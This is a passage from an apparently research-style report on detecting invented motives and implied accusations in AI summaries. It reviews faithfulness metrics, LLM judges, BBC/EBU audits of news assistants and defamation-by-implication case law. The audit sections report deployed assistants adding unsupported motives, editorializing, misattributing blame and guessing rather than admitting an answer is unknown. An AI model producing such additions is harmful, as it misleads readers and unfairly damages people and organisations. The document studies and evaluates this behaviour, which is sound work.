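Other rules may filter motives out. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* requires every claim to be verifiable, and *TriQua* (2026) prompts a model to select objective statements that someone could in theory check. A splitter might therefore leave out claims about Norvale's private intentions. *TriQua*'s format could help, because it attaches labelled qualifiers to a simple relation. If "to conceal a €4 million loss" stays attached to "Norvale changed its auditor" as a qualifier, the checker has to accept or reject the two together.

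*DecMetrics* (2025) proposes checking the splitter with a completeness score, which is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the claims together support the original sentence. The faulty split of D should score poorly, because a change of auditor in March and a €4 million loss don't establish concealment. But those claims contain almost exactly what the Norvale item contains, so an entailment model that could detect the missing purpose here could also have rejected D by comparing it directly with the item. The check therefore works only if the splitting was unnecessary. *MiniCheck* likewise reports that a good checker gains nothing essential from splitting.

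### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the source and the summary together and judges, for example, whether the source supports everything in the summary. It can combine the item's sentences, so it should accept A. It can also detect that the item gives no reason for the change and reject D. Unlike the other methods, it follows instructions, so a developer can tell it to look for purposes. The main risk is that it accepts the motive because it is plausible.

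Ramprasad and Wallace compared GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, with five other metrics, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. They trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as word overlap, to predict whether a summary was faithful, and counted a summary as hard if the classifier was confident but wrong. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries, and the older metrics got worse by the most. Summary D would probably be hard, because its 92% overlap with the item makes it look faithful.

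The judge was also the only metric that consistently rewarded real corrections without reacting much to harmless rewording. However, it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source. The researchers had it score summaries against articles from ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia articles with versions altered to contain false statements. With the altered articles, the judge scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With the unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

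If a real company had a well-known accounting scandal, a judge model might accept D because the scandal was in its training data, even if the article mentions only a change of auditor. A test that used only invented companies, such as Norvale, would miss this problem.

### The test on circumstantial inference

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) came closest to testing metrics on additions like D. The researchers had GPT-4 and the small model Alpaca-13B summarize everyday conversations, some written by linguists and others transcribed from speech. Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that the conversation contradicted or did not support, and one of the researchers sorted these passages by type. For comparison, the researchers used existing annotations of summaries by smaller models trained to summarize, including BART.

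About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences, a category the researchers introduced for plausible but unsupported additions, made up about 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries and 1% of those in BART's. Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the language models' errors and over 50% of the older models'. The newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, so plausible guesses were a larger share of their errors.

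The researchers explain these guesses with the same maxim of Grice's that helps explain D. Speakers leave out what they both know, and the model guesses what is missing. In one conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. In another, a couple discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls him "their son".

Ferracane and colleagues then tested how well various methods identify summaries with any kind of error. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. Where it shows two figures, they are the results with and without worked examples in the prompt.

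| Method | Older models' summaries | Language models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, average of best matches | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Direct question to an LLM judge | 72.1–73.0 | 60.3–61.6 |
| One prompt to list unsupported passages, then a check | 72.2–73.5 | 63.9–64.8 |
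| A separate prompt for each error type, then a check | 73.8–75.6 | 68.0–70.3 |

None of the entailment and question-answering metrics did better than guessing on the language models' summaries. The direct question did better, but its score was more than ten points lower on the newer summaries than on the older ones. Separate prompts recovered most of this loss. One of them defined circumstantial inference and told the judge to extract any passages that fit the definition, which the researchers report notably improved detection of such passages.

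QAFactEval's 39.8% is suspiciously far below 50%. The paper describes counting summaries that score above a threshold as unfaithful, although these metrics give higher scores to better-supported summaries. If that description is accurate, the procedure reversed the verdicts. Reversing them again would raise QAFactEval to about 60% and leave the other three metrics between 50% and 53%, so they would still be poor detectors.

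The best method also had trouble finding the faulty passages. With examples in the prompt, only 36% of the text it marked matched the linguists' annotations, and it found 31% of what they marked. The separate prompts may have had an advantage because the researchers based their error types on the same summaries, so a new set of errors would be a fairer test.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to accusations. Most of the published examples are harmless guesses about family ties and similar details, such as Cameron having a daughter. The researchers acknowledge that the stakes vary, and mention a summary that infers diabetes from a patient's conversation about blood sugar, but they didn't separate damaging inferences from harmless ones. A judge might be stricter about an accusation because it is serious, or more lenient because it explains suspicious facts.

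The final check could also let D through. It has the judge rate how well the conversation supports each marked passage, partly to avoid flagging passages that need only common sense. A reader can correctly infer by common sense that Cameron might be Peyton's father, but a suspicious reader might think a cover-up at Norvale is a common-sense inference too. All the models in the study are now old, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the summaries and served as the judge.

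### Recognizing what a text implies

The metrics described so far test whether a source supports what a summary states, so B should pass. To detect its hint, a model has to predict what readers will infer from B.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, with 10,000 short passages. Each passage comes with four statements: one it expresses explicitly, one it implies, one it leaves open and one it contradicts. In one passage, Teresa wants to know if Alicia would like to hang out later, and Alicia answers that she could do with a stiff drink. The implied statement is that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa.

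Classifiers trained on four standard entailment collections correctly labelled 91% to 98% of the explicit statements as entailed, but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. Few of the entailed statements in those collections were implied, between 4% and 16%. After training on the new dataset, the best classifier labelled 88.5% of the implied statements correctly. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 61% to 74% with only eight examples in the prompt.

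Training a faithfulness metric on this data could make it worse at rejecting D. The dataset treats implied statements as entailed, including some about people's attitudes. One passage says that Jeanette reluctantly complained to her homeowners' association about a neighbour's noise after many attempts to resolve the problem. The dataset labels the statement that Jeanette thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable as implied. A classifier that learns to read such attitudes into actions might also label the Norvale item as implying a wish to hide the loss.

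The same classifier might help a developer compare what a summary implies with what its source implies. The developer would test the statement "Norvale had something to hide" against both texts. If the summary implies it and the source doesn't, the summary has added a hint. This could catch B and C, which a metric that checks only stated facts would miss. But it would require a list of possible accusations, and nobody appears to have tried it on news. The dataset consists of conversations and social situations, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that models trained on it may do poorly on formal prose. They also note that readers from different cultures may disagree about what a passage implies.

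### Combining metrics

Developers sometimes combine several metrics because each has weaknesses. Ye and colleagues warn that even the best metrics detect subtle inconsistencies poorly and may give accurate text low scores. They use metrics to train summarizers, so a metric's mistakes can affect what a model later writes. For each document, a model generates two similarly worded summaries. The researchers score both with one metric based on sentence similarity and another based on entailment (SummaC), and keep the pair only if both metrics give the same summary the higher score. Training on these pairs improved several models' scores on other automatic metrics.

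Agreement between metrics is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. If the two summaries were A and D, both would closely resemble the source, and SummaC could give both a low score. The metrics might then agree on D by chance, and the summarizer would learn to prefer the accusation. Adding a metric that detects purposes would help more than adding another that compares wording.

### A ranking for invented motives

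The reasoning about D and the published tests together suggest the following order, from most to least likely to catch a motive like the one in D:

1. An LLM judge that checks each sentence separately, with a prompt that specifically mentions unsupported causes, purposes and inferences.
2. An LLM judge with a general question about support.
3. Methods that check grammatical links or separate claims, if they keep purposes and reject a sentence for a single unsupported part.
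4. Trained checkers, with MiniCheck ahead of AlignScore because it doesn't average over sentences.
5. SummaC and similar metrics that match single sentences.
6. Question-answering metrics that select only noun phrases.
7. Word overlap.

Strong LLM judges quite likely belong above the last three, because Ferracane and colleagues found a clear gap and GPT-5 did much better than the trained detectors in VeriGray. A specific prompt probably beats a general one, but this is less certain because it rests mainly on one study of conversations. The order of the third and fourth places is little more than a guess. A capable model inside a claim-splitting method could outperform a small trained checker, but a bad splitter could lose the motive.

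No test described here isolates accusations. FRANK groups errors in causal links with errors in pronouns, the analysis of InFusE covers wrongly linked statements of every kind, and the dialogue study groups family ties with everything else a model might infer. None of the other comparisons separates damaging errors from harmless ones. A metric could therefore rank first on every test and still miss most invented motives that imply wrongdoing. The ranking doesn't apply to B, because a perfect metric should accept it as faithful.

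## Audits of deployed news and search summaries

In the tests described so far, researchers gave a model a document and a prompt. Products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews also search the web and choose their own sources. Auditors compare these products' answers with the cited pages. They have found invented motives and misplaced blame, but none of the audits described here counts such errors separately.

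### The BBC and EBU studies

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants that can search the web: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. It drew the questions from trending Google searches and began each prompt with "Use BBC News sources where possible". It also lifted the blocks that normally keep the assistants off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They found a significant issue in 51% of the answers. The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*.

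The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the four assistants. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise had a material effect on the answer. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

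Both studies rated editorialization separately from factual accuracy and sourcing. The EBU defines editorialization as adding words that imply a point of view or value judgement not found in the cited source. Sourcing is whether an answer cites pages that support its claims. The table shows the percentage of answers in the EBU study with significant issues, calculated from the study's published counts. The accuracy column excludes errors in direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

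| Assistant | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Editorialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Copilot | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Gemini | 72 | 14 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 15 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini had the lowest rate of factual errors but the highest rate of editorialization, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Gemini's higher rate of editorialization may come partly from how it named its sources. In 54% of its answers, it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about them, such as "according to CBC News" in an answer that cited nothing from CBC. The journalists counted an opinion as editorialization only if a reader might attribute it to their broadcaster, so an assistant that keeps naming the broadcaster will get a worse score for the same opinions.

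This definition protects the broadcaster's reputation for impartiality but doesn't necessarily protect the people in the story. Suppose an assistant wrote summary D, claiming that Norvale changed its auditor to conceal a loss, and cited a BBC article. A BBC reviewer could mark the sentence as editorialization because the BBC would appear to be accusing Norvale. If the assistant cited only a newspaper, the sentence would fall outside the category, even though it would damage Norvale just as much.

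The rates also depend heavily on whether minor issues count. Across the four assistants, 6% of answers that used or claimed to use a broadcaster's content had significant editorialization, and about 20% had significant or minor editorialization. The published counts from the BBC study give about 8% and 29%.

### Motives and colouring that the sources lacked

One answer in the EBU study contains a clear invented motive. The German broadcaster ZDF asked Perplexity how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, and it replied that he had used "his own, politically motivated formula". Perplexity cited two ZDF articles, neither of which described the formula that way. The question was only about the calculation, so it doesn't explain the added motive. ChatGPT's answer to the same question from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF added an adverse judgement rather than a motive. It called Trump's methods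 "simplistic, even flawed" and cited RTBF, which had used neither word.

When the BBC asked Perplexity why Iran had attacked Israel in October 2024, Perplexity answered that Iran had at first shown "restraint" and called the attack "a calculated response to Israel's aggressive actions". None of the sources it cited described either country's conduct in those terms. The wording makes Iran seem deliberate and Israel seem to blame, much as "quietly" and "emerged" slant summary C.

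The same sentence called the attack "an attempt to deter further Israeli operations". In the published comment, the reviewer objected to the descriptions of restraint and aggression but not to this stated purpose. Perplexity's main source was an analysis of the conflict, which may well have discussed Iran's aims. But a reviewer looking for editorialization might notice a loaded adjective sooner than an unsupported claim about purpose.

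Some editorialization is flattering. Copilot ended an answer about the Labour Party's promises by calling them "a comprehensive plan that aims to tackle some of the UK's most pressing issues", and the BBC reviewer also marked this as significant editorialization. The category therefore covers praise as well as blame, so its 6% rate in the EBU study does not measure how often summaries make accusations.

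### Blame in other categories

Other damaging additions went into the accuracy category. One of the BBC's questions in the EBU study was about Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", but the BBC article it cited said that the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The BBC reviewer called the answer "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. ChatGPT changed only the order of events, but the new order suggests that the police did nothing until the court ruled. An insinuation can therefore come from a wrong date, as here, or from correctly dated events, as in summary B.

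The accuracy category also includes false causes. When ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot misleadingly implied that the controversy had led to his resignation as an adviser to Trump. Gemini told Radio France that the gesture was part of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacists and other groups, which is a claim about his intent. Gemini took this from a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets". The reviewers treated Gemini's version as opinion presented as fact because it left out that attribution.

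An assistant can also give an accusation too much authority by attributing it to the wrong speaker. In the BBC study, Perplexity wrote that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry had criticized the early response in Wales as "passive, slow and disjointed", but the words came from a lawyer for bereaved families. An inquiry's finding carries much more weight than one party's argument, so the answer was unfair to the Welsh authorities even though the lawyer did make the criticism.

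Summaries can misstate attitudes in the same way. Perplexity reported that the family of the broadcaster Michael Mosley felt "relief" that he had come so close to safety before he died. His widow had said that they were "taking comfort" from it. The reviewer recorded this as an inaccuracy, though it does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, sorts such errors into detailed types. It lists unsupported causal links under accuracy and says they deserve special care because of their legal and ethical implications. It has separate types for unattributed opinion, editorialization and claims that the cited page doesn't support, but none for motives. D could fit three of these types, and the guide allows one answer to have several types, so adding up the counts for each type would count some invented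 motives more than once.

### Questions that ask for a reason

Several of the EBU's 30 questions asked directly for someone's motive, so its results are relevant to the idea that users' requests help produce invented motives. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant issue, compared with 16% for each of "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?" and "Why does Zelensky not wear suits?" Asking for a motive evidently doesn't always lead to a bad answer.

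The EBU suggests that assistants do better on stories that change slowly and worse on complicated timelines. Another likely explanation is that Trump and Zelensky have both discussed their reasons in public, so an assistant can report them, whereas Norvale hasn't explained its change of auditor. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini, when asked a question nobody could answer, "tries to fill the gap with explanation" instead of saying the answer was unknown. Of the study's 3,113 questions, which included extra ones on local stories, the assistants declined to answer only 17.

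The question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" contains an accusation, and 40% of the answers to it had a significant issue other than sourcing. The Swedish broadcaster SVT found that Gemini had attributed an unsupported attitude to SVT itself, listing it among Orbán's critics when it had only reported the criticism. The 40% figure covers every kind of issue except sourcing, so it doesn't show whether an accusing question leads to more accusing answers. To test this, the auditors would have had to ask about the same events in both neutral and accusing terms.

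### Reviewers, questions and newer models

The journalists had the expertise to notice subtle distortions, but they worked for organizations with a stake in the result. The EBU wants AI companies to link prominently to its members' work and wants regulators to enforce existing law against those companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four products but couldn't remove a general suspicion of AI. The published examples partly make up for this, because readers can compare the quoted answers with the reviewers' objections.

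Another weakness is that reviewers may judge the same response differently. A small test in the BBC study found only moderate agreement between them. In the EBU study, the rate of significant editorialization ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 15% at another. The assistants may have behaved differently in different languages, or the reviewers may have applied different standards. Each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue its reviewers had marked. This would remove unjustified complaints, but it wouldn't find invented motives that the reviewers had overlooked.

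The choice of questions also limits how far the rates generalize. The BBC and EBU used popular questions about major news stories and asked the assistants to prefer the broadcasters' own reporting. An obscure company such as Norvale would have fewer sources, and a user wouldn't normally name a preferred broadcaster. The auditors didn't choose questions to provoke mistakes, so the results don't represent a worst case either.

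The BBC's own results from the two rounds suggest that the assistants improved. Significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37% of answers, failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and editorialization also fell. However, the second round used different questions, and because the organizers had to choose them further in advance, fewer were about developing stories. The second round also used free products, while most of those in the first were paid versions.

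The two studies show that popular assistants have added motives and blame to the news, but their percentages describe products from 2024 and 2025. All these assistants have since changed. In the second round, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Google's AI Overviews

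The EBU study left out AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, because Google often didn't show one for the news questions the team tried. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited them using 55,393 trending US searches on 19 kinds of topic, run over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. It showed them less often for politically sensitive topics.

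The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. They found 11.0% unsupported. About 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages, and about 7.0% had no counterpart in the text they could retrieve.

The second group would include D, but also harmless additions and probably some claims whose support was in text that the researchers' software failed to capture. The method may also miss motives that are lost when it splits sentences into claims.

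A per-claim rate can understate how often readers encounter unsupported claims, because each overview contains many claims. The published figures imply about 7,600 overviews with an average of 13 claims each. If unsupported claims were spread at random, more than three-quarters of overviews would contain at least one. The true share is lower if these claims cluster in some overviews, as they probably do.

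Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the system builds its answers from web pages. The study covers only AI Overviews, so its 11% figure doesn't refute this comparison with other products, but it does show that citing pages isn't enough to keep unsupported claims out. More credible sources wouldn't necessarily help, as Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims were supported.

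*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives a medical example of a plausible addition. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, though none of the cited pages gave that advice. The model may have added it because it is familiar advice. The researchers could score only about half of the 24,060 statements they collected. For the rest, Google had cited no page, or the researchers couldn't retrieve a page that might have supported the statement.

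*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test of newer products by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Current chatbots can therefore often reject a false premise, which should make them less likely to accept the premise of "Why did Norvale hide its loss?" But fact-checkers have probably already debunked many of the propaganda claims, whereas a chatbot would find nothing online to confirm or refute a suspicion about Norvale.

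## Defamation by implication: when courts treat a hint as a statement

The journalists who audited AI assistants objected to what some answers suggested but had no settled rule for when a suggestion counts as an error. Judges have had to develop such rules because people sue newspapers over hints as well as statements. Defamation means publishing something false that damages a person's or organization's reputation. In defamation by implication, the false meaning comes from a hint, the order of the facts or an omission, even though each stated fact may be true. The main cases concern human writers, and courts disagree about how much a writer must do to be responsible for a reader's conclusion.

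### The Memphis shooting

In June 1971, the Memphis Press-Scimitar reported that a woman had shot Ruth Nichols in the arm. According to the article, the attacker had arrived at the Nichols home "and found her husband there with Mrs. Nichols", then fired at both of them. Readers concluded that the attacker had caught the two having an affair. In fact, Mrs Nichols's own husband and two neighbours were there too, and all five had been sitting and talking in the living room in the middle of the afternoon.

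The reporter said he had taken the story from police records. The arrest report mentioned only the attacker, the attacker's husband and Mrs Nichols, while a separate offence report mentioned the other three people. The two sides disputed whether both reports were available when he wrote the article. Mrs Nichols testified that callers told her she had finally got caught, and that she changed her telephone number four times.

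The newspaper argued that every material fact in the article was true. Writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court, Brock (1978), in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols*, rejected this defence and held that a jury could hear the case. He compared the article's effect on a reader with the effect that the full facts would have had. Nobody who knew about the other three people would have inferred an affair, so the article as a whole was false even if its individual statements were literally true. (One of them wasn't. The article put the shooting at night, which makes the scene more suggestive, but Brock's reasoning didn't depend on this.)

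This comparison works well for summaries because an evaluator has the full source. A summarizer given the offence report could have produced much the same article by leaving out three people. The report would support almost every sentence in the summary, so a metric that checks sentences one at a time would probably pass it.

Suppose the Norvale item had a fourth sentence saying that the old auditor's contract had run out in March. Summary B ("Norvale changed its auditor two months before reporting a €4 million loss") would then omit the fact that explains the change, much as the Memphis article omitted the other people in the room. But B omits nothing from the actual item that would clear Norvale. Like B, the item puts the two events side by side, and it adds that Norvale did not reply to questions, so a reader of B may be no more suspicious than a reader of the source.

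### Inference and endorsement

Almost any accurate report of something unusual will lead some readers to think badly of someone. If that were enough for liability, reporters could rarely publish such facts safely. In *White v. Fraternal Order of Police*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, therefore set a stricter test (Mikva, 1990).

Robert White, a police lieutenant, took a routine drug test before his promotion to captain, and the police clinic's first test was positive for marijuana. The clinic should then have sent the sample to an outside laboratory. Instead, it had White give a second sample, and a member of the department carried both to the laboratory. The laboratory found no drugs in either. Two years later, the police union described these irregularities in letters to the federal prosecutor and the mayor, and the Washington Post and NBC reported the story. White accepted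 that much of the published information was true, but he sued over the implication that he had used drugs. He also claimed that the union had accused him of bribery in the letters.

Mikva divided the question into two steps:

1. Decide what damaging inferences a reader might reasonably draw from the true facts.
2. Decide whether the author has done something beyond reporting those facts that suggests the author intends or endorses the inference.

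The union's letters met both conditions. They said the first result "should easily have been confirmed" by the laboratory, which suggested that the result was correct. They also cited the bribery laws just after mentioning people who subvert tests for gain, "such as promotion". White was the only person in the letters who had been promoted after an irregular test. The Post and NBC reports contained many of the same facts but did not meet both conditions.

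Mikva based the endorsement condition on earlier cases. In one, an article said that an expert witness had received $5,000 a day, while the opposing company paid its witnesses $250 to $500. The direct comparison suggested that the expert's testimony was for sale. In another, Newsweek accurately reported that a teenager had accused a politician of rape, but left out that federal authorities had called the allegation unfounded. The court held that the report did not imply guilt.

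The Newsweek case is hard to reconcile with the Memphis one if an omission alone can create a damaging meaning. Mikva answered that the Tennessee court had found the affair implied in the article's own words, and had used the missing facts only to show that the implication was false. He left open whether an omission could ever count as endorsement.

Under this test, a judge looks at what the words suggest about the author's attitude, whether or not the author intended the inference. An evaluator can assess a machine-written summary the same way.

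In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder, Incorporated*, Hall (1993) applied the test to an article about a charity run by Roger Chapin. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, the charity sold $15 packs of snacks for American soldiers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported "hefty mark-ups", asked whether Chapin or the soldiers would benefit more, and said it was unclear where the rest of the money went. Chapin sued, arguing that the article implied he was pocketing it.

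Hall required "an especially rigorous showing" from anyone who sues over the implications of true facts, and Chapin lost. A question can be defamatory if a reader would reasonably take it as a false assertion, but Hall considered the reporter's questions a legitimate invitation to look into the charity's finances. The actual mark-up was even higher than the reporter had estimated.

Chapin also complained that the article implied "fraudulent concealment" by mentioning that he had declined an interview. Hall replied that "no comment" was too common a response to imply that. The article also said he had declined because he considered earlier coverage unfair. By this reasoning, the last sentence of the Norvale item ("It did not reply to questions") doesn't imply that Norvale was hiding anything, although the item gives no reason for the silence.

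New York's intermediate appeals court adopted the endorsement test in *Stepanov v Dow Jones & Co., Inc* (Feinman, 2014). The magazine Barron's had published a 40-paragraph article about a $230 million tax fraud in Russia, and three of the paragraphs linked a firm founded by Maxim Stepanov to a shell company that had made a suspicious payment. Stepanov argued that private individuals shouldn't have to show that an author endorsed the damaging inference. Feinman answered that this argument confused the meaning of a text with the publisher's fault. Public figures have to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, which requires evidence about the publisher's state of mind. The endorsement test concerns only the language of the publication, so it applies equally to private individuals and public figures.

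Feinman concluded that the article implied only that the payment had several warning signs of money laundering and that the bank should have reported it, not that Stepanov's firm had taken part in the fraud. A text can therefore endorse one suspicion without endorsing a more serious one.

### Virginia's objection

American courts have never agreed on a single rule. Cohn (1993), in *The Problem of Indirect Defamation*, found that a few states rejected claims based on implication. Connecticut's highest court, for example, refused to allow such claims by public figures unless the article had left out material facts. By contrast, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Defamation by implication claim must go to jury* (1996) that a federal appeals court held that private individuals in Minnesota could sue over a misleading juxtaposition of facts.

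Virginia's Supreme Court rejected the endorsement condition in *Pendleton v. Newsome* (Russell, 2015). Seven-year-old Amarria Johnson had died at school after a classmate gave her a peanut. Her mother, Laura Pendleton, said she had told the school about the allergy, supplied an emergency plan signed by a doctor and brought in an adrenaline injector, which a clinic assistant told her to keep at home. After the death, school and health officials made public statements about parents' duties. Several said a doctor's orders could not be carried out if the parent had not supplied the plan or the medicine.

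These may have been true as general statements about school policy, and none of them said that Pendleton had failed to do anything. But news reports had already identified her, and officials had also said that privacy laws made it hard for them to "correct misinformation". Russell held that, in this context, the statements could imply that she was responsible for her daughter's death.

Russell refused to require that the words themselves suggest endorsement, because this would protect anyone who "intentionally defames another by a careful choice of words". Camp's mobsters rely on similar protection when they deliver a threat in innocuous language. Russell also thought that *Chapin* called for more caution because it involved the press, public figures and a matter of public concern.

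Virginia did not make writers liable for every inference a reader might draw. At trial, Pendleton would still have to prove that the officials intended the implication, but she could use evidence from outside their statements, such as their emails. Intent could be harder to prove for someone harmed by a text whose author intended nothing than for someone harmed by a cunning speaker, because the words alone might suggest endorsement under Mikva's test even though nobody had the intention that Virginia requires.

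The main argument for the endorsement condition is that a reporter can check whether a statement is true but can't foresee everything readers might conclude from it. Connecticut's court said that the media would be "unduly burdened" if they had to watch for every possible implication of true facts. Cohn accepted that implications are harder to guard against than false statements, but proposed dealing with the problem through the rules on fault, by requiring public figures to prove an intent to deceive and private individuals to prove recklessness.

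That argument is weaker when the aim is to evaluate summaries rather than to award damages. A developer can revise a misleading sentence without paying anyone or suppressing the facts in it. If B misleads readers, the developer can replace it with A, which conveys the same information and is only two words longer.

### The Norvale summaries under both rules

Under Mikva's test, B would probably not be defamatory. A reader could reasonably infer a cover-up, but the only sign that the author endorses that inference is the choice to use the loss to say when the auditor changed. A juxtaposition was enough in the expert-witness case, but that article explicitly contrasted the fees, and the large difference between them seemed to need an explanation. Companies change auditors for many ordinary reasons, and some will report a loss soon afterwards.

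In Virginia, B could support a claim if people were already arguing publicly about whether Norvale had hidden losses, and the publisher's emails showed that it wanted to strengthen the accusation. Without such evidence, a claim over B would probably fail there too.

C ("Norvale quietly changed its auditor before a €4 million loss emerged") would have a good chance of meeting the endorsement condition. "Quietly" and "emerged" suggest that the author believes Norvale was hiding something, and the author could have reported the bare facts without either word. If Norvale had announced the change in a press release, "quietly" would also be false, and the publisher could no longer rely on the defence that all the stated facts were true. In Virginia, a court would treat the loaded words as evidence of the publisher's intent but would also consider the circumstances.

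D ("Norvale changed its auditor in March to conceal a €4 million loss") makes the accusation expressly, so a court wouldn't need a theory of implication to find it. The remaining questions would be whether the accusation was false, whether it caused harm, whether the publisher was at fault, and whether a claim about motive is a statement of fact.

An evaluator shouldn't adopt the legal approach to falsity. Cohn explains that, since a 1986 Supreme Court decision, private individuals who sue the American press over matters of public concern have had to prove that the statement was false. Norvale would therefore have to prove that it didn't change its auditor to hide the loss. An evaluator can show that D is unfaithful using only the item.

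### Whether a motive is a fact

The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer can't avoid liability just by presenting an accusation as an opinion. A statement about a matter of public concern loses the full constitutional protection given to opinion if it implies facts that someone could prove false. Two appeals courts have applied this principle to statements about motives and reached different results.

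In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf, Incorporated* (Posner, 1993), Luther Haynes sued over a history of Black migration from the American South. The book described how he left his wife for a woman who had a job and fewer children, and Haynes complained that it falsely implied he had left for financial reasons. Posner rejected this complaint mainly because Illinois law required proof of financial loss for an accusation of that kind. But he added that the claim about motive was probably an opinion, since "anyone is entitled to speculate on a person's motives from the known facts".

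The case supported this view because nobody disputed the facts about the two women's finances, the book gave readers those facts, and the author didn't claim to have inside information. Readers could see how he had reached his conclusion and could reject it. Hall made a similar point about "hefty mark-ups", because the Inquirer had shown how it estimated the costs.

Posner went further and said that Haynes's motives "can never be known for sure (even by Luther)". This can't be a general rule, because courts decide questions about motive all the time. Russell treated motive and intent as ordinary issues of fact, which a party may prove by circumstantial evidence. He was discussing the motives of people accused of defamation, but the motives of the people they write about are not obviously harder to prove.

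*Nunes v. Lizza* (Colloton, 2021) concerned a motive much closer to the one in D. In 2018, Esquire published an article by Ryan Lizza about Devin Nunes, then a Republican member of Congress, whose family had sold its farmland in California and bought a dairy farm in Iowa. The article said that the family had tried to conceal the move. Lizza wrote that other farmers had helped him understand "why the Nunes family might be so secretive", and then said that dairies in the region tended to depend on undocumented workers. The caption in the print edition used the word "quietly", as C does.

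Nunes said the article implied that he had conspired to hide the farm's use of undocumented workers. A lower court had rejected this reading, partly because the relevant passages were scattered through the article. The appeals court held that a reasonable reader could connect them. The headline referred to a "politically explosive secret", and hiring undocumented workers explained why the secret would damage a politician who supported strict immigration enforcement.

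Lizza and the publisher argued that nobody could verify the alleged implication. Colloton disagreed. He reasoned that a conspiracy requires knowledge and an agreement, so the implication was true or false depending on whether Nunes knew about the farm's hiring and agreed with others to keep it secret. Colloton also noted that readers expect investigative journalism to convey facts.

The decision allowed the case to continue but didn't establish that the implication was false. Lizza and the publisher later won on grounds unrelated to motive. In a second opinion in *Nunes v. Lizza*, Colloton (2025) held that Nunes had not shown any financial loss. He had won re-election in 2018, his campaign funding had risen from nearly $13 million to more than $26 million in the next election cycle, and after leaving Congress he took a job with a starting salary of $750,000. His relatives and their farm,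 who had also sued, lost because they had no evidence of a good reputation before the article or of lost business after it. The court didn't reconsider its view that the implication was verifiable.

These cases suggest that a motive counts as a provable fact if it meets two conditions. It has to involve something evidence could settle, such as what a person knew, planned or agreed to. The text also has to present it as information, not as the author's guess from facts the reader can see. The alleged conspiracy met both conditions, while Haynes's supposed wish for a more comfortable life met neither.

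D very probably meets both too. Board minutes or emails could show whether anyone at Norvale expected the loss in March and wanted to hide it. D also states the motive without hedging. A columnist who set out the same facts and wrote "my guess is that Norvale hoped a new auditor would be less strict" could argue much more convincingly that this was an opinion.

The columnist's defence doesn't easily apply to a summary. Readers expect a summary to report what the source contains, so a motive in it looks like information from the source even if the summarizer guessed it. Adding "perhaps" would make the guess more obvious, but readers might still think the source had raised the possibility.

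### The English scale of meanings

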